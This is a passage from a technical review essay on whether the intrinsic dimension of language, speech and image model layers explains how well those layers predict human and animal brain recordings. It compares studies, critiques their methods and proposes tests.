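The brain scores stayed almost the same across layers, even though the representations became steadily less similar the further apart the layers were. Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores depend largely on information about word meanings, which a model keeps in every layer.

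A comparison with static word vectors supports the same conclusion. In the English data, FastText vectors had an average score of 0.020, compared with 0.014 for the last layer of multilingual BERT. Context is still relevant, because when BERT's input embeddings and last layer were combined in a single regression, the last layer added explanatory power in 46 regions and the input embeddings added none in any region. BERT's last layer was also not its best, so comparing FastText with a middle layer would have been fairer.

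The study's strengths are that it includes far more people than the podcast studies, covers three languages, and always tests on a whole section of the audiobook that was not used to fit the regression. With dozens of listeners per language, the researchers could also test whether a difference between layers holds across people, which is difficult with only three listeners.

### What could explain the disagreement

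The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 3 (fMRI), 9 (ECoG) | 112 (fMRI) |
| Speech per listener | About 20 hours (fMRI), 30 minutes (ECoG) | 94 to 99 minutes |
| Unit of analysis | Voxels or electrodes | 416 regions |
| Context for each word | At least 256 tokens | The current sentence |
| Models with measured intrinsic dimension | Six language models, three speech models | Multilingual BERT |
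| Points used for intrinsic dimension | One per unrelated passage or clip | Up to 8,000 tokens per language |
| Estimator | GRIDE | TwoNN |

The most important difference is probably how the studies measured intrinsic dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello took the last token from each of 10,000 unrelated passages. Yang and colleagues sampled tokens from the text they had already run through the model, so many points came from the same sentences or repeated the same common words. The nearest neighbour of one "the" may well be another "the", so the TwoNN estimate could largely reflect how much a single word's vector varies between contexts. The two studies may therefore have measured different properties, so a peak at layer 10 in one need not contradict a mid-depth peak in the other.

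The amount of data per person also matters, because each person needs a separate regression. A 94-minute audiobook gives about 2,800 brain images, compared with about 33,000 per person in the podcast data. With only 2,800 images, the regression cannot estimate its weights precisely enough to detect small differences between layers.

A check by Yang and colleagues suggests they were close to this limit. They normally assumed a standard shape for the blood response. The average score fell from 0.014 to 0.008 when they instead let the regression fit five separate delays, which increased the number of columns from 768 to 3,840.

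Their scores are very low, whereas the best layers in the podcast study averaged above 0.1 across the cortex. The podcast study averaged repeats of its test stories, which explains part of the gap but should not change the shape of the curve.

Averaging across the 49 English listeners offsets some of the noise and gives a much more reliable profile than any one listener's, so the mismatch with intrinsic dimension may well be real for this model. But this is only one model, and Yang and colleagues did not measure the intrinsic dimension of GPT-2 or Mistral-7B, which are closer to the models in the podcast studies.

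Mistral-7B was also the model in which the layers differed most. About a quarter of its pairs of layers differed significantly in at least one region. Layers 1 and 14 differed most, in 58 of the 416 regions. Layer 14 of 32 lies within the range where Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found Mistral's peak in intrinsic dimension. If layer 14 predicted brain activity better than layer 1, the result would fit the podcast studies quite well.

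Short contexts could also have flattened the curve. Early layers can do little more than identify words, so the middle layers gain their advantage by combining words over longer stretches. A model that receives one sentence at a time has fewer words to combine. Yang and colleagues note that *The Little Prince* has fairly simple grammar and a mostly linear story, which might further reduce the value of context.

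Finally, the relation between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction may be less dependable in small models. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers, as do Pythia-160M and WavLM-base, the two models in the podcast study in which intrinsic dimension also failed to follow fMRI prediction across layers.

The two conclusions are partly compatible. Most of a layer's brain score could come from word information shared by all layers, as Yang and colleagues propose, while intrinsic dimension tracks the smaller differences between layers. Caucheteux and King found that the output layer scored only about a fifth lower than a typical middle layer, so the differences that intrinsic dimension could explain are modest. Running OPT and Pythia on the audiobook recordings, with intrinsic dimension measured on unrelated passages, would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or from the brain data.

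### Captions and the visual cortex

Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues extended the comparison to vision in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (July 2026). They used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs without captions. The researchers ran captions for 906 of the photographs through language models and used the resulting vectors to predict activity in areas of the visual cortex that respond to faces, bodies or places.

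The best results came from Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, ordinary language models that their developers trained further to represent the meaning of whole texts. Bavaresco and colleagues found that encoding performance in both models peaked just after the last stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension. The best layers were 26 to 29 in Qwen3 and 31 to 35 in KaLM.

They see this as agreeing with the findings on language, but the agreement is loose. If encoding performance peaks after intrinsic dimension, it is still rising in some layers where intrinsic dimension is falling. The main text does not report a correlation between the two curves. These models also had more than one stretch of high intrinsic dimension, which makes it easier to find one that ends near the encoding peak. A stricter test would specify in advance which stretch should matter and how far after it the encoding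 peak may come.

The set of captions could also affect the estimate, because it contained six captions for each image. A caption's nearest neighbours may often have been other captions of the same image. With small neighbourhoods, GRIDE would then partly measure how much those captions differ from each other, rather than how much the images differ.

Bavaresco and colleagues also compared the models with the brain by testing whether images with similar captions produced similar brain activity. Qwen3 matched face and body areas best at layer 24, again just after the high-dimensional stretch, but matched place areas best at layer 31. KaLM matched place areas best at layer 46, well after its best layer for face and body areas. A model has only one curve of intrinsic dimension for a given set of texts, so that curve cannot follow the match with both kinds of area when the two peak at such different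 depths.

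## Whether high dimensionality causes better brain prediction

In most of the models that Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested, intrinsic dimension and encoding performance peak in nearby layers. There are three possible reasons. High dimensionality might help the regression by giving it more independent features to combine. Rich features of language might raise both dimensionality and encoding performance, which would make dimensionality a by-product. Or both might change with depth but be otherwise unrelated.

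These explanations predict different results when researchers change a layer and leave its position in the model alone:

| Explanation | Add dimensions without language content | Tune a layer to predict the brain better | Lower a layer's dimension but keep its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dimensionality helps the regression | Score rises | Dimension probably rises | Score falls |
| Rich features raise both | Score hardly changes | Content rises, usually with dimension | Score stays about the same |
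| Both depend on depth | Score does not change | Dimension does not change | Score does not change |

### What determines the regression's error

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that predicts how well a ridge regression will perform. The paper tests the formula on image networks and recordings from the visual cortex, but the mathematics applies to any set of features.

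For each PCA direction $i$ of a layer's vectors, the formula combines the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ (the layer's variance along that direction) with the alignment $W_i$, the share of the brain signal's variance that lies along it. With $p$ training samples, the expected error, as a share of the signal's variance, is

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i, \qquad E_i = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

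The numbers $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are the same for every direction. They depend on the amount of data, the ridge penalty $\alpha$ and the full list of eigenvalues:

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

The error along direction $i$ shrinks as $\lambda_i$ grows. A regression therefore needs much less data to learn the part of the brain signal that lies along a layer's strong directions than the part along its weak ones.

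Suppose there are 500 brain images to learn from and the penalty is negligible. If the layer varies equally along $D$ directions, with $D$ greater than 500, the formula gives an error of $1 - 500/D$, which is 50% for 1,000 directions. The table compares this with a layer of 2,000 equal directions and with a layer that has 100 directions of variance 1 and 900 of variance 0.01.

| Layer | Participation ratio | Where the brain signal lies | Error |
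|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal directions | 1,000 | Anywhere among them | 50% |
| 2,000 equal directions | 2,000 | Among the first 1,000 | 75% |
| 100 strong and 900 weak directions | 119 | Among the strong ones | 0.03% |
| 100 strong and 900 weak directions | 119 | Among the weak ones | 69% |

Doubling the number of directions makes the prediction worse here, because the new directions contain none of the signal and the regression must estimate more weights from the same data. The layer with a participation ratio of 119 predicts the brain signal far better than the first layer when its strong directions match that signal, and worse when they do not.

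Extra dimensions can also improve prediction when they supply information the layer lacked. If a layer does not vary at all along a direction that contains part of the brain signal, the regression cannot learn that part, however much data it has.

The formula assumes the brain responds identically every time to the same stimulus, which is far from true of fMRI data. Even so, it closely predicted the actual errors of 516 layers from 32 image networks, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in two of the four visual areas tested and 0.90 in the other two.

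Since eigenvalues and alignments enter the formula separately, Canatar and colleagues could calculate the error for one network's eigenvalues combined with another's alignments. They did this for a trained image network and an untrained copy, predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. The trained network's alignments gave a low error with either set of eigenvalues. In the primary visual cortex, however, the eigenvalues of early layers gave a lower error than those of late layers, regardless of the alignments. A layer's eigenvalues can therefore affect the error, but the participation ratio, which depends on eigenvalues alone, did not correlate well with error in their data.

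The formula does not include intrinsic dimension. Two layers with the same eigenvalues and alignments have the same expected error, even if one layer's representations lie on a 10-dimensional surface and the other's on a 50-dimensional one. Linear regression predicts brain activity from a weighted sum of the features, so a higher intrinsic dimension can help only by changing the eigenvalues or improving the alignment with the brain signal.

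### Whether regression scores reward dimensionality

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* that a high regression score may reveal more about linear regression than about the brain. They describe a case in which the models that best predicted neural activity did not match key properties of the circuit that produced it. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it.

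Schaeffer had already connected the problem to dimensionality in a summary of research on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Other researchers had claimed that artificial networks predict activity in the mouse brain region containing these cells almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer suggested that deep networks might give the regression higher-dimensional features than competing models do, which would trivially raise their correlations.

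Canatar and colleagues' formula supports this only in part. A model with more directions is more likely to include the ones that contain the brain signal, but if a model with fewer directions already includes them, the extra directions raise the error. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found that the raw number of features in image networks correlated modestly with scores in one visual area (0.46) and did not correlate significantly with scores in another.

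The argument is also weaker for layers of a single language model than for different models, because every layer gives the regression the same number of input features. But layers can differ in how many directions carry most of their variance, and in three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B that number tracks encoding performance about as closely as intrinsic dimension does. The regression might therefore predict brain activity better from middle layers partly because of how their variance is distributed across directions.

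Another concern is that linear regression is flexible enough to fit the right and wrong explanations of brain activity about equally well. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) calls this a loss of specificity and notes that some researchers have proposed stricter ways to match models to brains. If several layers fit brain activity well for different reasons, the scores alone are not enough to identify those reasons.

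### High-dimensional random features

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested whether dimensionality is enough by itself. They used *random Fourier features*, which can have a high intrinsic dimension without any training on language. They gave each word a random input vector $x$, multiplied it by a matrix of random numbers, and applied a wave function to the results. In the standard version of this method, feature $j$ out of $D$ is

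$$z_j(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos(\omega_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where the numbers in $\omega_j$ come from a bell curve and $b_j$ is a random shift. Raising $D$ gives more features and spreads the points over more dimensions. The researchers used 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features, measured their intrinsic dimension on text from the Pile, and then fitted encoding models with them in the usual way.

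These features predicted brain activity much worse than language model layers of the same intrinsic dimension, so dimensionality alone does not determine encoding performance. Their score rose with each increase in intrinsic dimension, but the gains became very small above about 150, and the fMRI correlation levelled off near 0.04. The best layers of the language and speech models scored above 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension. The ECoG results were similar.

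The shortfall is not due to a lack of columns either, since 2,048 is also the length of OPT-1.3B's vectors.

Intrinsic dimension and the number of columns increased together, so either could have caused the small rise in the score. The explanation also depends on whether a word kept the same random vector each time it occurred, which Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello do not specify. If it did, a wider set of features would have given the regression more information for telling words apart and learning a separate response to each. If each occurrence got a new vector, the features could reflect only when words occurred and how quickly, which Hadidi and colleagues found to predict brain activity to some extent.

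The experiment is strong evidence that high intrinsic dimension is not sufficient for better brain prediction, but dimensionality could still help features that already contain information about language. Researchers could test this by adding random features to a layer that predicts brain activity well, rather than replacing the layer with them. Canatar and colleagues' formula suggests that the score would stay the same or fall slightly.

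Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that a layer's high intrinsic dimension is probably a by-product of learning rich features, some of which happen to help predict the brain. That fits the results. They later say the random features show that high intrinsic dimension is "necessary but not sufficient", but the experiment cannot show that it is necessary. The random features predicted the brain poorly whether their intrinsic dimension was low or high, and none of them contained what a language model learns.

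### Tuning a speech model on brain recordings

Brain-tuning further trains an existing model on brain recordings. Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) did this with speech models in *BrainWavLM*, as did Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) in *Improving semantic understanding in speech language models via brain-tuning*. According to Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, both groups found that tuning increased the semantic content of the models' representations. The tuned models also matched higher-level brain regions outside the auditory cortex better than the originals did.

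Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello applied the method of Vattikonda and colleagues to WavLM-base-plus, the smaller of their two WavLM models. They tuned it through layer 9 of 12, which they describe as the best layer for predicting the brain, although their table of peak positions lists the fMRI peak at layer 10. They tuned a separate model for each of the three fMRI participants, and each model processed four seconds of audio at a time. Encoding performance, semantic content and intrinsic dimension all rose for every participant.

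This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intrinsic dimension and encoding performance are connected only through depth, because the researchers changed both within the same layer. The training of Pythia-6.9B had already provided evidence against this idea.

Brain-tuning is much less informative about the other two explanations, because it can change anything in the weights that makes the predictions better. The model might have improved because its representations spread over more dimensions, or the extra dimensions might have come from new features that improved the predictions. All three quantities would rise together in either case.

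The semantic measure is also narrower than its name suggests. It is based on how well a layer can predict a static word vector for the word being spoken. A layer that became better at recognizing individual words would score higher even if it represented the meaning of sentences no better.

WavLM-base-plus is also an unusual choice because its brain scores do not follow intrinsic dimension across layers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello chose it because its encoding performance depended more on low-level properties of the sound than any other model's did. It probably had the most room for improvement from tuning, so a language model whose middle layers already match the brain well might respond differently.

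Its intrinsic dimension is also harder to measure. For layer 9 they used $k = 1$, the setting most exposed to noise. Doubling the neighbourhood size moved the original model's intrinsic dimension peak from layer 9 to layer 6. Some of the increase after tuning could therefore be small-scale noise, especially since the training target, fMRI, is itself noisy.

### Tuning on a language model instead

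In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tuned the same layer of WavLM-base-plus to predict Llama-3-8B's representations of the same input, without using any brain data. Encoding performance and semantic content rose again in the middle layers, but intrinsic dimension did not.

The control shows that tuning this layer does not automatically raise intrinsic dimension, which makes the increase after brain-tuning more interesting. But in the control, the model also became better at predicting the brain, and its layers contained more semantic information by the same measure, without any rise in intrinsic dimension. At least in this model, then, encoding performance can improve without higher intrinsic dimension, which undermines the connection that the main experiment seemed to establish.

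This fits poorly with the explanation that high dimensionality helps the regression. Better alignment explains it more easily, because a layer's strong directions could come to match the brain signal more closely without the number of dimensions changing.

The control is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the rich-features explanation, in which more semantic content always brings more dimensions. If tuning on Llama made the layer lose details of the sound as it gained details of the words, its intrinsic dimension could have stayed the same. Tuning on brain recordings might instead make the layer keep both, since the auditory cortex responds to sound and other areas respond to meaning. Probing both tuned models for acoustic features would test this.

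Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also conclude from brain-tuning that predicting the next word leaves out features useful for predicting brain activity. The experiment offers little support for this because the tuned model, WavLM, learns by filling in masked stretches of speech rather than by predicting what comes next. Their discussion incorrectly calls it autoregressive. Tuning OPT or Pythia on brain recordings would be a more direct test.

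### Separating semantic features from geometry

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate content from dimensionality within a layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, each with 16,384 or 32,768 features. GPT-4 then labeled each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other. One semantic feature responds to words for emotional states, such as "terrified" and "furious". Two human annotators checked a sample and disagreed with about 14% of the labels.

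The brain data came from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. Guo and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each group of features, using only voxels in the brain's language network. GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best at layer 24 of 48, where all features together reached a correlation of 0.304. Semantic features alone reached 0.285, although they made up 41% of the total, while the remaining 59% reached 0.189.

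| Layer of GPT-2 XL | Participation ratio | All features | Semantic features | Same number of random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 312 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| 24 | 847 | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| 44 | 198 | 0.198 | 0.132 | 0.107 |

The random features are drawn from the autoencoder's own features, so many of them are semantic too. Semantic features barely outperform them at layer 4 but do so by a large margin at layer 24. This suggests that the middle layer predicts brain activity well because of what its semantic features represent, not just because it has more of them.

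Participation ratio also peaks at layer 24, so dimensionality and semantic content rise together between layers 4 and 24. Comparing layers 4 and 44 is a little more useful, because layer 4's participation ratio is more than 50% higher, yet the two layers predict the brain about equally well.

Guo and colleagues ran three further controls for geometry at layer 24. A random projection to 847 dimensions reached 0.201, a random selection of features with matched dimensionality reached 0.218, and PCA features reached 0.251. The semantic features reached 0.285, higher than all three controls, so Guo and colleagues conclude that geometry alone does not explain the match with the brain.

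That conclusion is plausible, but the random projection is hard to interpret because the paper does not specify what the researchers projected. If they projected the layer's own 1,600-dimensional vectors, they discarded almost half of the directions and some of the layer's content. If they projected noise, the result would be a purer test of dimensionality, like the random Fourier features. Those features scored far lower, but the scores are not comparable because theirs were for the whole cortex rather than the language network.

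Guo and colleagues report that replacing the semantic features with their average values lowered the squared correlation by 0.14, but they report a total of only 0.092 for all features. A drop cannot be larger than the starting value, so the two figures must come from different voxels or different calculations. A participation ratio of 847 is surprising for the middle of a GPT-2 model, because Li and Subramani found that a few directions dominate the variance there. The two studies may have measured different sets of vectors.

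These problems affect the geometric controls and the removal experiment more than the comparison between groups of features. The semantic features' higher score supports the view that content matters more than the number of dimensions. But the semantic features may still need many dimensions to score as well as they do, since Guo and colleagues estimate that group's participation ratio at about 1,200.

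### Testing whether high dimensionality is necessary

To find out whether high intrinsic dimension is necessary for good brain prediction, researchers would have to lower it in a layer that predicts the brain well, keep the layer's useful content, and see whether the prediction score falls. None of these experiments does that. When Hong and colleagues used PCA to reduce each model's vectors to 50 numbers, encoding performance dropped considerably, but the reduction also removed information.

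There must be some lower limit on the number of dimensions a layer needs to predict brain activity. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that, in networks trained to output continuous values, the features lose information needed to reconstruct those values when their intrinsic dimension falls below that of the values. By the same reasoning, a layer that predicts many different voxels probably needs at least as many dimensions as the predictable part of their combined activity. Nobody knows whether this minimum is close to the peak dimensionality or far below it.

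Researchers could test this using the encoding model's weights, which show which combinations of a layer's features predict brain activity. They could find these combinations on the training stories, keep the 10 or 20 that account for most of the predicted activity across all voxels, and discard the rest of the vector. The intrinsic dimension of what remained could not exceed the number of combinations kept. They could then fit a new regression and test it on stories they had not used to choose the combinations.

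If removing dimensions at the peak hardly changed the brain prediction score, most of the dimensions there would be irrelevant to brain prediction. If the score fell, the result would be harder to interpret. A layer that represents 30 unrelated properties of a text needs about 30 dimensions. Losing some of those properties would lower both the dimensionality and the score, even if dimensionality had no effect of its own.

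## Evidence from vision and hearing: comparisons between whole models

The language studies mostly compare layers within a model. Research on vision and hearing more often compares whole models, and its results seem to conflict. Image networks tend to predict activity in the visual cortex better when their linear effective dimension is higher, but also when their local intrinsic dimension is lower.

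### Image networks with more linear dimensions

Many researchers expected good vision models to represent images in few dimensions. To recognize a dog, a network has to ignore lighting, pose and background, so it might do best by discarding most of the variation between images.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found the opposite. They studied 568 layers from 46 convolutional image networks, most of which used the common ResNet design. Some networks were trained on labelled images, some on unlabelled images, and others not at all. For each layer, they averaged each feature over all image positions, then computed a linear effective dimension from the PCA variances across 10,000 photographs.

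Elmoznino and Bonner then used each layer to predict activity at 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques shown 3,200 images. Layers with a higher effective dimension predicted activity better on held-out images, and they describe the correlation as strong. They found a similar relation in fMRI recordings of four people looking at pictures of 810 objects.

The 568 layers are not independent, because each network contributes several. Effective dimension also tends to rise with depth, so depth alone could produce a correlation. Elmoznino and Bonner therefore compared the same layer across different networks, which also keeps the number of units constant. The correlation was still strong, and it also held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them.

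The relation was weaker in other visual areas and absent in macaque primary visual cortex. The recordings from that area used simple synthetic textures, and predicting responses to them may not require many features. When Elmoznino and Bonner fitted a hump-shaped curve to each area's results, the best effective dimension appeared to be higher in later areas, so more dimensions may help only up to a point.

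They explain the main result with a simulation, in which models with more directions are more likely to include some that match the brain's. Dimension largely determines which model predicts best when models differ a lot in dimension and only a little in how well their strong directions match the brain's, but it hardly matters when they differ mainly in that match.

Which of these situations applies depends on the models. Canatar and colleagues found that participation ratio did not correlate well with prediction error in their image networks. Conwell and colleagues also found no correlation across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner respond to Conwell and colleagues by arguing that some designs rescale the variances without changing what the network represents, so effective dimension is comparable only between similar designs. This defence is reasonable, but it limits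 their finding to convolutional networks with similar designs, and they leave open whether it extends to transformers or to language.

The extra dimensions seem to contain useful information. Elmoznino and Bonner gave the networks 50 new object categories, with 50 example images each, and assigned every test image to the category with the nearest average vector. Layers with a higher effective dimension classified the images more accurately. This fits the view that rich features raise both a layer's dimensionality and how well it predicts brain activity.

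### A weaker relation in hearing

The same kind of measure explains much less in audio models. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested nine publicly available networks and ten of their own. The networks' tasks included recognizing words, identifying speakers and classifying sounds. The brain data came from two fMRI studies, with 8 and 20 participants, who all heard the same 165 two-second natural sounds.

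The effective dimension of the networks' layers ranged from about 1 to about 65. It accounted for 19% of the variation in brain scores between layers in one dataset and 20% in the other (correlations of about 0.44 and 0.45). Some layers with similar dimensions had very different scores. Noise in the brain data cannot explain the weak relation, because the trained layers' scores in the two datasets were almost perfectly correlated ($R^2 = 0.98$).

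Tuckute and colleagues also considered whether regression favours high-dimensional layers by giving them more chances to find a combination that fits. They checked this with *representational similarity analysis*, which tests whether sounds that produce similar activity in the model also produce similar activity in the brain, without fitting weights to individual features. Effective dimension accounted for 15% and 18% of the variation in these scores, so regression alone does not explain the weak relation.

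Networks trained to recognize speech in background noise predicted brain activity better than those trained on clean speech. Networks trained on several tasks at once gave the best overall predictions.

### Lower local dimension and better prediction

Yu and colleagues found the opposite relation when they measured intrinsic dimension from neighbours. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people each viewing thousands of photographs. Their main analysis covers ConvNeXt models, a newer family of convolutional networks, and an appendix lists 60 of them.

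They ran the photographs through each pretrained model and reduced each resulting vector to 300 numbers with PCA, so that every regression had the same number of predictors. They then fitted a ridge regression for each voxel and measured the share of variance it explained on held-out images. They concentrated on the extrastriate body area, which responds to pictures of bodies. In that area, the median model reached roughly 60% of the noise ceiling.

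For intrinsic dimension they used the Levina-Bickel estimator, at first with 100 neighbours. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension did better in three ways:

- They predicted activity in the extrastriate body area better.
- They classified images more accurately on ImageNet, a standard test.
- Their vectors agreed more closely with those of the most accurate model. Yu and colleagues measured this by predicting each model's vectors from the other's and averaging the two scores.

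The correlations were strongest with small neighbourhoods and weakened as the neighbourhoods grew. Two other estimators gave similar trends, and some correlations changed sign at large scales. Yu and colleagues also estimated the dimension within a set of 1,000 neighbours of one image. The correlations held there but weakened in random sets of 1,000 images. They conclude that local geometry matters more than global geometry.

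Their brain results support that conclusion less clearly than their accuracy results. When they extended the analysis to 51 models from four families, they used the neighbourhood size that had worked best for each comparison. This was 50 for accuracy and for agreement between models, but 1,000 for brain prediction, which is too large to be very local. Choosing the size from earlier results also tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is. In the main text, they report a negative correlation between dimension and brain prediction, but in an appendix they describe it as positive in every participant. They present the appendix result as confirming the main text, so the discrepancy may be a slip.

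Model size is another possible explanation. Models with more parameters had lower intrinsic dimension (correlation −0.76), predicted brain activity better and classified images more accurately. The same was true of models trained on more images. Lower dimension could therefore be a by-product of whatever makes large, well-trained models better. Comparing models with the same size and training data but different intrinsic dimensions would help separate these effects.

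The reduction to 300 numbers could contribute too. A model whose variance is spread over many more than 300 directions would lose more of its content than a model with few strong directions. Elmoznino and Bonner kept 1,000 numbers. Nobody has shown that the reduction affects the sign of the relation, but repeating the regressions with different cut-offs would test this.

### How the results can all be true

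A network's representations can have a high linear effective dimension and a low local intrinsic dimension, like a curve that keeps turning in new directions. If the best image networks are like this, the findings of Elmoznino and Bonner could be right, and so could those of Yu and colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of measure can vary separately. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained small recurrent networks on 20 simple tasks and found no correlation between participation ratio and their own local estimate of intrinsic dimension. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Its activity lay close to the surface of a cone, on which two numbers (the time elapsed and the direction) could locate any point. But the cone was bent and tilted, so a linear method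 counted seven dimensions.

The weakening that Yu and colleagues saw at larger scales also fits this explanation, but a neighbour-based estimate is not a linear measure, even with large neighbourhoods. A direct test would compute both measures for the same networks and compare them with the same brain recordings.

The difference between linear and local measures cannot explain the contrast with language models, because GRIDE also relies on neighbours. In most of the language models that Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the brain better. Here it may matter that they compared layers within a model, whereas Yu and colleagues compared models. An invented example shows how both relations could hold:

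| Layer | Model A: intrinsic dimension | Model A: brain score | Model B: intrinsic dimension | Model B: brain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Late | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.13 |

Within each model, the correlation between dimension and score is 1. But at every depth, model B has the lower dimension and the higher score. When all six layers are analyzed together, the correlation is about 0.08, which looks like no relation. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

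Something like this could happen in real models. Within a model, the middle layers might have the highest dimension because they represent the most features. A better model might represent the same features with less irrelevant variation, so its dimension would be lower at every depth.

For local intrinsic dimension, this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require brain scores and intrinsic dimensions for every layer of many models, including those Yu and colleagues used. The conjecture also cannot explain why Yu and colleagues disagree with Elmoznino and Bonner, who found their positive relation even when comparing the same layer in different networks.

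The limited evidence from language models doesn't fit the example very well. The relation stayed positive when Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello pooled the layers of nine models, although they had first adjusted intrinsic dimension for vector length. Larger Pythia models also have higher peaks, and larger language models usually predict the brain better. Comparing language models might therefore give a positive relation, whereas comparing image networks gave a negative one.

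### How many dimensions brain responses have

A model needs many dimensions to predict a brain area only if the area's own responses vary along many dimensions. But in the simulation by Elmoznino and Bonner, high-dimensional models generally predict activity better even when the brain's responses have few dimensions, so the best model's dimensionality does not reliably indicate the brain area's.

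In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded large populations of neurons in mice viewing natural images. The variance along the $n$-th PCA direction was proportional to $1/n$, a pattern called a *power law*, so the hundredth direction had a hundredth of the variance of the first.

Natural images also follow a power law, but the pattern in the neurons remained when Stringer and colleagues removed the power law from the images. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar pattern in macaques, based on only 166 neurons. Many of the layers that best predicted brain activity in Elmoznino and Bonner's study also had eigenspectra close to $1/n$.

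With a power law, the number of dimensions depends heavily on how many directions the researchers can measure. If the variances followed $1/n$ exactly, the usual linear measures would give:

| Directions measured | Participation ratio | Directions for 99% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 928 |
| 10,000 | 58 | about 9,070 |

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found a power law in people too. Like Yu and colleagues, they used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which participants saw the same photographs more than once. Using seven-eighths of the photographs, they found the directions along which responses to the first and second viewings varied together. They then measured how much the responses varied together along those directions for the remaining eighth. Random noise differs between viewings,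 so on average it adds nothing to this measure.

The signal followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, out to thousands of directions. The signal in most individual directions was too weak to detect reliably, so Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over groups of them. They conclude that the dimensionality of the visual cortex is "ill-defined", because any single number mainly reflects the size of the dataset.

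That conclusion depends partly on the measure. In one participant, the variance fell roughly as $1/n^{1.6}$. With this exponent, the participation ratio would level off at about 4.5 however many directions the researchers measured, even though the weak directions still held reliable information. Tuckute and colleagues calculated effective dimensions of 8.75 and 5.32 for the responses to sounds in their two fMRI datasets. Such low figures are compatible with a long tail of weak directions.

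Exponents are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the method. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, which reanalyses the mouse data, reports that noisy responses make exponents hard to estimate, especially when there are more neurons than trials. Counting noise as signal would make the responses look higher-dimensional than they are, and discarding every weak direction would make them look lower-dimensional.

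The number of stimuli also limits how many directions can be measured, so 165 sounds allow at most 164. When Gauthaman and colleagues compared different people, they could use only the 766 photographs that all eight had seen at least twice, and detected shared directions over about two orders of magnitude instead of four. They expect more photographs to reveal more shared directions.

PCA could also overstate the dimension if the responses lie on a curved surface. Fadanni and colleagues therefore applied their local method to the mouse recordings, and it too supported a high-dimensional surface. Their method fits the distances between all pairs of points in a neighbourhood, so it requires far fewer points than methods based on nearest neighbours. On artificial recordings known to have 40 dimensions, it estimated about 29, whereas TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator gave no more than about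 10. Such severe underestimation could hide real differences between models with high intrinsic dimensions.

Some brain scores are insensitive to the long tail. Gauthaman and colleagues found that representational similarity analysis hardly changed when they cut one person's brain data to ten directions before comparing it with another's. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, similarly found that they could cut an image network to fewer than ten dimensions, the ones it shared most with other networks, with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Because the measure is insensitive to the remaining dimensions, this result doesn't show that ten are enough. Gauthaman and colleagues argue that voxelwise encoding models also give little weight to weak directions, so a model could miss most of the tail and still score well.

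No comparable measurement seems to exist for language. Gauthaman and colleagues' method needs thousands of different stimuli, each presented at least twice. Photographs take only seconds each to repeat, but repeating 20 hours of stories would require another 20 hours in the scanner. In the podcast data that Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used, participants heard only the three test stories more than once. Researchers could apply the method to those stories, but so little material would reveal only the strongest directions.
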